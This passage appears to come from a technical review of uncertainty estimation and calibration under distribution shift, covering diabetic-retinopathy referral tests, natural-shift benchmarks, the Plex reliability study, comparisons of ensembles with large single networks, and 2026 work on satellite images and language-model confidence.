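Referring uncertain cases to a doctor works well for every method in the table on American scans, but it hardly helps the ordinary network on Indian scans. After a doctor takes the 70% of Indian cases the network is least sure about, it still misdiagnoses about 128 of the remaining 879. The ensemble of dropout networks has the highest accuracy on American scans but gains almost nothing from referral on Indian ones. Ensembles of variational networks do best on Indian scans, although Ovadia and colleagues could not get variational inference to work well on ImageNet.

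The area under the ROC curve (AUC), a common measure of diagnostic accuracy, would not have revealed the problem. AUC is the chance that a random diseased scan gets a higher probability of disease than a random healthy one. For the ordinary network, it rose from 87.4% on American scans to 92.2% on Indian ones. Only the dropout methods met the British health service's standard for automated screening on the American scans, while nearly all the methods met it on the Indian scans.

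Expected calibration error (ECE) only partly indicates how much a model's accuracy will improve when uncertain cases are referred. On Indian scans, dropout has an ECE of 0.09 and the deep ensemble 0.08, but referring the least certain half of cases raises accuracy by 1.3 percentage points for dropout and 4.9 for the ensemble. Referral works best when the wrong diagnoses are the least certain ones, which a low ECE does not ensure.

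Band and colleagues conclude that for most methods, referring the most uncertain Indian scans works no better than referring scans at random. Their AUC figures support this more clearly than their accuracy figures. Referring half the cases lowers the deep ensemble's AUC from 94.2% to 91.2% but raises its accuracy. The two can move in opposite directions because AUC depends on how the remaining cases rank against each other. If few diseased scans remain and the network confidently classifies some of them as healthy, AUC can be low even though most diagnoses are right.

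The networks' uncertainty was also a poor indicator that the Indian scans were unfamiliar. A network that was more uncertain about them would usually assign a random Indian scan higher uncertainty than a random American one. The ordinary network did so only 37.6% of the time, and the deep ensemble 41.7%. Only variational inference and its ensemble exceeded 50%, and only slightly. A hospital that set its referral threshold using American scans would therefore probably refer a smaller share of the Indian ones, even though most methods were less accurate on them.

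### More severe disease

For the severity shift, Band and colleagues trained networks on scans with at most moderate disease and tested them on 3,524 scans with severe or proliferative disease, the two worst grades. Moderate disease already counts as sight-threatening, so every scan in this test set does too, and accuracy is the share of these cases that the network detects.

The ordinary network detected 74.4% of them, the deep ensemble 74.5% and dropout 86.4%. One form of variational inference detected only 52.0%. These figures cannot be compared directly with the ordinary network's 87.9% accuracy on the milder test set, because about 85% of the scans in that set show no sight-threatening disease.

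Uncertainty was more useful here than under the country shift. When the networks referred half of the severe cases, detection among the rest rose to 93.2% for the ordinary network, 89.8% for the deep ensemble and 99.5% for dropout. Dropout also had a lower ECE than the deep ensemble, 0.06 compared with 0.15. The best method therefore depended on the kind of shift, even with the same disease and network design.

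The ranking of methods also depended on tuning. In the results above, Band and colleagues chose all settings using data like the training data, as Ovadia and colleagues had mostly done. They then repeated the country test, also using 733 separate Indian scans to choose the settings but not to train the networks. The accuracy of the weakest variational method on the Indian test scans rose from 72% to 85%, and its ensemble's ECE fell from 0.10 to 0.03, the lowest of any method. The method's accuracy on American scans rose too, so part of the gain came from replacing settings that were generally poor. The deep ensemble's ECE hardly changed. Letting only some methods use shifted data for tuning could therefore reverse the ranking.

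### Eight tasks with natural shift

Roschewitz and colleagues tested calibration across a wider range of changes, using the 420 networks described earlier.

| Task | Training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| Breast density in mammograms | One type of scanner | Five other scanners and another image type |
| Disease in chest X-rays | One collection | A collection with other patients and scanners |
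| Grade of diabetic retinopathy | United States | France and India |
| Tumors in tissue samples | Three hospitals | Two hospitals with different staining |
| Animals in wildlife photographs | Some camera locations | Other locations |
| Objects in 345 classes | Photographs | Drawings, paintings and other images |
| Living things and general objects (two tasks) | Some subtypes of each class | Other subtypes |

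Several findings agree with the tests on artificial corruption, including the advantage of ensembles. The researchers built each ensemble from three networks drawn at random from a pool with different designs, so this advantage is not limited to the original method of training one design several times.

The agreement extends to changes in training. Roschewitz and colleagues combined label smoothing with a penalty on very confident predictions. Without later correction, this gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and about half the ECE of standard training on the two subtype tasks. After correction, no training method was consistently better than the standard one. This fits Minderer and colleagues' argument that label smoothing mainly prepares a network for a certain amount of shift.

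The researchers also tried adding unrelated images, photographs of textures, to the data used for temperature scaling. They added about one for every ten ordinary examples and labeled each with equal probability for every class. Fitting these labels favors a higher temperature, which lowers confidence on every input. Adding the textures improved the calibration of single networks under shift, even for medical scans that look nothing like textures, but often worsened it on ordinary data.

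For ensembles, the texture images often made calibration worse under shift as well. Averaging already lowers confidence, so the additional correction may have made the ensembles underconfident. The results suggest that gains under shift often come from making a model less confident everywhere, which worsens results on ordinary data.

Results for methods designed for robustness also changed under natural shift. Energy-based scaling, which chooses a temperature for each input, had achieved the best results on artificially corrupted photographs, but it also uses unrelated images, which ordinary temperature scaling does not. When Roschewitz and colleagues gave both methods the same texture images, temperature scaling did at least as well. Another method, which adjusts confidence according to the distance from known examples, helped considerably on mammograms, had little effect on several tasks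 and made some results on tissue samples worse. These mixed results are a reason for caution about SNGP, which also relies on distances between features.

Pretraining helped more consistently. Networks finetuned from large pretrained models were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, whichever correction the researchers applied. After testing model size separately, the researchers attributed the improvement to pretraining. This supports Hekler and colleagues' suspicion that training matters as well as design. Correction after training still helped the pretrained networks. The best calibration on both ordinary and shifted data came from finetuning pretrained models, applying temperature scaling to each one and averaging their predictions.

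## Plex and the reliability of large pretrained models

In 2022, Tran and colleagues introduced Plex, short for "pretrained large model extensions", a set of changes to existing pretrained models meant to make them more reliable. They borrow the term "reliability" from engineering and use it for a model's ability to work consistently in real-world settings. They divide reliability into three areas and test these with ten types of task. Three years later, Roschewitz and colleagues found that pretraining improves calibration under natural shift.

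| Area | Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Calibration | Match its confidence to its accuracy |
| | Selective prediction | Hand over the cases it is likely to get wrong |
| | Open-set recognition | Detect inputs from unknown classes |
| | Label uncertainty | Match the spread of labels people give to an ambiguous image |
| Robust generalization | In-distribution data | Predict well on ordinary test data |
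| | Covariate shift | Predict well when the inputs change |
| | Subpopulation shift | Predict well on rare or unseen groups |
| Adaptation | Active learning | Choose the examples that people should label next |
| | Few-shot learning | Learn from 1 to 25 examples per class |
| | Few-shot uncertainty | Give good confidence after so few examples |

The tests use 40 datasets of images and text. The researchers finetuned models on 14 of them and kept the other 26 for testing under shift. They also built two datasets. ImageNet ReaL-H keeps the individual labels people gave each photograph, so researchers can compare a model's probabilities with the share of people who chose each label. NaLUE contains more than 50,000 requests to chatbots, sorted into about 260 intents such as ordering food.

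A model has to do well on all of these tasks using the probabilities it normally produces. Researchers can finetune it on each dataset, but they cannot design a special score or tune the method for a single task. Tran and colleagues adopted this rule because earlier methods for open-set recognition often improved detection but made performance on other tasks worse.

### Extending a pretrained model

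ViT-Plex, which classifies images, builds on the Vision Transformer and comes in three sizes, with 22, 87 and 325 million parameters (the numbers a network learns). T5-Plex, which handles text, builds on Google's T5 language model and has 77, 250 or 880 million parameters. Both use BatchEnsemble, the efficient ensemble whose members share most of their weights, but only in some of the later layers to save time.

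ViT-Plex adds a heteroscedastic last layer to account for noisy labels. T5-Plex adds a Gaussian-process last layer, so its uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. It omits SNGP's limits on the earlier layers because Tran and colleagues found that pretrained features already keep different inputs far enough apart.

On ImageNet, BatchEnsemble did better when the researchers used it in both pretraining and finetuning than when they added it only for finetuning. Members added at finetuning all start with the same pretrained weights and differ only in their small, randomly initialized vectors. Finetuning is shorter than pretraining, so the members probably have too little time to develop useful differences.

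The changes to the last layer can be left until finetuning, which replaces that layer with one for the new task's classes. A different last layer in pretraining can affect the finetuned model only through the features below it, and this effect turned out to be small. The heteroscedastic layer improved results on the pretraining data, but the gain did not carry over to the finetuned models.

T5-Plex follows this recipe only in part. It starts from the published T5 models and adds both changes during finetuning, because new pretraining would have taken too much computing power.

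### What improves with scale

Tran and colleagues combine their results in a reliability score, the average of 139 metrics for images and 54 for text, each rescaled from 0 to 100. The score rises with model size and, for images, with the amount of pretraining data, which came from either ImageNet-21K or JFT, a Google collection of up to 4 billion images. In a separate test with ten labeled examples per ImageNet class, models pretrained on 300 million JFT images stopped improving at 73.0% accuracy. With 4 billion images, accuracy reached 74.6% after half as many training steps.

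The training loss on JFT closely predicts the overall vision score, with a correlation of −0.977 (a lower loss goes with a higher score). The correlation is about as strong for robust generalization (−0.973) and adaptation (−0.982), but weaker for uncertainty (−0.762). Pretraining performance predicts the individual metrics well, except for the two that measure calibration, which it predicts poorly.

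One reason may be that calibration also depends on how long finetuning lasts, which a loss measured before finetuning cannot reflect. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, followed several networks through training, including a Vision Transformer and the language model Llama3-8B. Expected calibration error (ECE) on held-out examples reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy hardly improved.

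Plex improves calibration. On ordinary images, its average expected calibration error (ECE) was about half that of the unmodified pretrained models, which was already low. On shifted images, it reduced ECE by about 0.03.

For open-set recognition, Tran and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that a model gives higher confidence to an image from a known class than to one from an unknown class. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In one of the harder tests, a model finetuned on CIFAR-100 receives images from CIFAR-10, which has similar photographs but different classes. The largest ViT-Plex reached 0.954, compared with 0.929 for the unmodified model.

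This gain depends heavily on the rule against special scores. In their appendix, Tran and colleagues replace confidence with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features z lie from the nearest class:

distance = min over k of (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

Here μ_k is the average of the features in class k, and Σ describes how features vary within classes, so a deviation counts for less in directions where images of the same class often differ. With this score, the unmodified model reached 0.982 and Plex 0.984. Someone who only wants to detect unfamiliar images would therefore gain much more from changing the score than from switching to Plex. However, the computation grows with the number of classes, and the researchers considered it too slow for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

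Pretraining also made uncertainty useful for active learning. The researchers compared picking images at random with picking those for which the model's two highest probabilities were closest. With ViT-Plex pretrained on JFT, picking uncertain images matched the best accuracy of random picking with 36% fewer labels on ImageNet and 10% fewer on Places365, a dataset of scenes. Without pretraining, picking uncertain images brought no gain.

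### Where Plex falls short

An ensemble trained from scratch correctly classified 91.6% of the American retina scans from Band and colleagues, compared with 90.0% for the largest ViT-Plex. Tran and colleagues suspect that ViT-Plex did worse because retina scans look too different from its pretraining images. ViT-Plex also scored lower on aerial images and on microscope images of colon tissue, which are just as unlike ordinary photographs.

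On the Indian scans, however, Plex was more accurate, at 88.8% compared with 87.6%, and its negative log-likelihood was much better, at 0.45 compared with 0.92. The accuracy gain came from the Plex extensions, since the unmodified model with the same pretraining had an accuracy of only 85.5%. But that model already had a negative log-likelihood of 0.49, so pretraining or the larger network probably accounts for most of the improvement in the probabilities.

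Referring more of the uncertain Indian scans to a doctor still did not steadily raise accuracy on the remaining scans for any pretrained model in the test. Past a certain point, referrals removed correct diagnoses and left confident mistakes in. This did not happen with the scans of more severe disease.

Plex also has trouble detecting chatbot requests that fall within the chatbot's general subject but have a specific intent it doesn't cover. Its AUROC on these requests was 0.890, compared with 0.917 for plain Monte Carlo dropout. BatchEnsemble alone reached 0.909, so adding the Gaussian-process layer made detection worse. Google's summary of the study, *Towards Reliability in Deep Learning Systems* (Tran and Lakshminarayanan, 2022), nevertheless presents recognizing such requests as one of T5-Plex's strengths. Every method easily detected requests on entirely unrelated subjects, with AUROCs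 of at least 0.98.

The reliability score hides such failures and mostly measures adaptation. The unmodified vision model scores 91.13 for robust generalization, 92.71 for uncertainty and 84.65 for adaptation, but 85.99 overall. The overall score can be this low only if adaptation makes up about four-fifths of the 139 metrics, probably because the few-shot tests cover nine datasets with four different numbers of examples each. The strong correlation between pretraining loss and the reliability score is therefore largely a correlation between pretraining loss and few-shot results.

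The overall score can even rise while scores in the other two areas fall. Tran and colleagues also tested a mixture of experts, a network that sends each patch of an image through only some of its parts. Its overall score of 86.76 was higher than the unmodified model's, but its scores for robust generalization (90.52) and uncertainty (91.97) were lower.

Rescaling the metrics causes further distortions. Halving an ECE of 0.02 raises its rescaled score by one point out of 100, and the average of 139 metrics by less than 0.01 points. The researchers treat a uniform guess as the worst possible negative log-likelihood, although confident errors can produce higher values. With two classes, a uniform guess gives 0.69, while the retina ensemble had 0.92 on Indian scans.

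Outsiders cannot fully check the results either, because JFT is not public. Tran and colleagues released their code and the models trained on public data, but many of their best vision results come from JFT. BatchEnsemble can give smaller gains with public data. In the test with CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, it raised AUROC from 0.924 to 0.934 with pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a gain of 0.010, compared with 0.025 with JFT. Outsiders also cannot tell which of the supposedly unknown classes the models had already seen in JFT.

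### One large model or several small ones

Ovadia and colleagues showed that an ensemble does better than a single network the size of one member. Tran and colleagues compared ensembles with larger single networks. Moving up one size of ViT-Plex takes about four times as much computation, as does using an ensemble of four networks. Adding members always helped, but one larger model tended to beat an ensemble of four smaller ones. BatchEnsemble adds little computation in Plex, so Tran and colleagues could use it in the largest model too.

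In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) question whether ensembles have any special advantage under shift. They measure the uncertainty of a prediction as 1 − Σ p_k², which is zero when one class has all the probability. As in Band and colleagues' split of entropy, the uncertainty of the averaged prediction is the members' average uncertainty plus their disagreement. Disagreement is now the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. For example, if two networks give a patient a 0.9 and a 0.5 chance of disease, their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The averaged prediction is 0.7 and has an uncertainty of 0.42, so the disagreement is 0.08.

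Averaging the two networks' predictions lowers the Brier score by the same 0.08. If the patient has the disease, the networks score 0.02 and 0.50, an average of 0.26, while the ensemble scores 0.18. Disagreement therefore measures how much averaging helps, but it is not necessarily specific to unfamiliar data.

To test this, Abe and colleagues trained 13 ensembles of five networks each on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. As expected, the networks in an ensemble disagreed more on shifted photographs than on ordinary ones. But disagreement was nearly the same for shifted and ordinary photographs on which the individual networks were equally uncertain. The individual networks were less certain about the shifted photographs, and disagreement rose with their uncertainty.

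The researchers then compared ensembles with more than 200 single networks. Networks that are more accurate on ordinary photographs are usually more accurate on shifted ones, and the relationship is close to a straight line. Ensembles fell on the same line, so they were no more robust than a single network with the same accuracy on ordinary data. The researchers also found no extra robustness when they used the Brier score or negative log-likelihood, or when they tested dropout and BatchEnsemble. They could not make the comparison with ECE because a single network's ECE on ordinary data hardly predicts its ECE under shift. A related measure that squares the calibration gaps also showed no extra robustness.

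This seems to conflict with the 2019 control, in which doubling a network's width did not help. But the extra width did not raise accuracy under medium or strong corruption either, so the control does not show what happens when a single network matches an ensemble. In an example from Abe and colleagues, one wide network had the same Brier score as an ensemble of four smaller ones on CIFAR-10 (0.084) and on a new set of similar photographs (0.210). The wide network and the ensemble also improved on mostly the same images, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.76.

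The two results suggest that a larger network can replace an ensemble if the extra size makes it accurate enough, which does not always happen. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that such a network can be difficult to train. Large pretraining datasets probably make it easier, which would explain why larger models did so well in the Plex study. But averaging remains a simple way to improve an existing model, and Roschewitz and colleagues found that it still helped finetuned pretrained models.

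### Tests of pretrained models in 2026

In August 2026, Lehmann and colleagues tested how well pretraining protects calibration on satellite images. They compared eight networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images with seven pretrained on ordinary photographs, training only a new final layer on each. On clean images, both groups had an average ECE below 0.04.

Synthetic cloud at the third of five strengths lowered average accuracy from 84% to 34%. The ECE rose to 0.400 for the satellite group and 0.241 for the other group. Temperature scaling left these values almost unchanged, at 0.403 and 0.251. Setting aside the least confident tenth of the images stopped helping as the shift grew, because many wrong predictions had high confidence.

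The Gaussian-process final layer, similar to the one in T5-Plex, helped under severe cloud but raised ECE on clean images from 0.036 to 0.108, so it would only suit a user who expects a lot of cloud. It was also harder to train, and the first version gave unstable results for several networks.

The satellite group had a higher ECE than the other group for all three types of corruption at all five strengths. This complicates the Plex study's idea that a model is more reliable when its pretraining data resemble the task. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the satellite networks' features change too little when an image deteriorates, so the final layer's confidence stays too high. But their evidence is correlational, and one network with similarly rigid features was the least overconfident of all. The two groups also differed in design and size.

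Calibration on clean images barely predicted calibration under shift. At the third strength of cloud, the rank correlation between the two was 0.07, where 1 would mean that the networks ranked in the same order by calibration on both sets of images. Minderer and colleagues found much closer agreement in 2021, but they tested fully trained classifiers on ordinary photographs. Lehmann and colleagues did not test whether finetuning the whole network, as in Plex, would make its calibration more robust.

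Language models face a similar problem when they state their confidence on unfamiliar tasks. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, to estimate their chance of being right both before and after working through a question. The training used only mathematics problems. On new mathematics problems, the final estimates had an ECE of 0.028 for the smaller model and 0.022 for the larger one. On difficult science questions, ECE was 0.093 and 0.025, so the larger model remained well calibrated. But on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, each model answered only about 5% correctly, and ECE rose to 0.296 and 0.399. For the smaller model, this implies an average confidence of about 35% if it was overconfident throughout. Training that rewarded only correct answers gave a far higher ECE, at 0.789 and 0.942. Both models are small by the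 standards of 2026, so the strongest models may behave differently.
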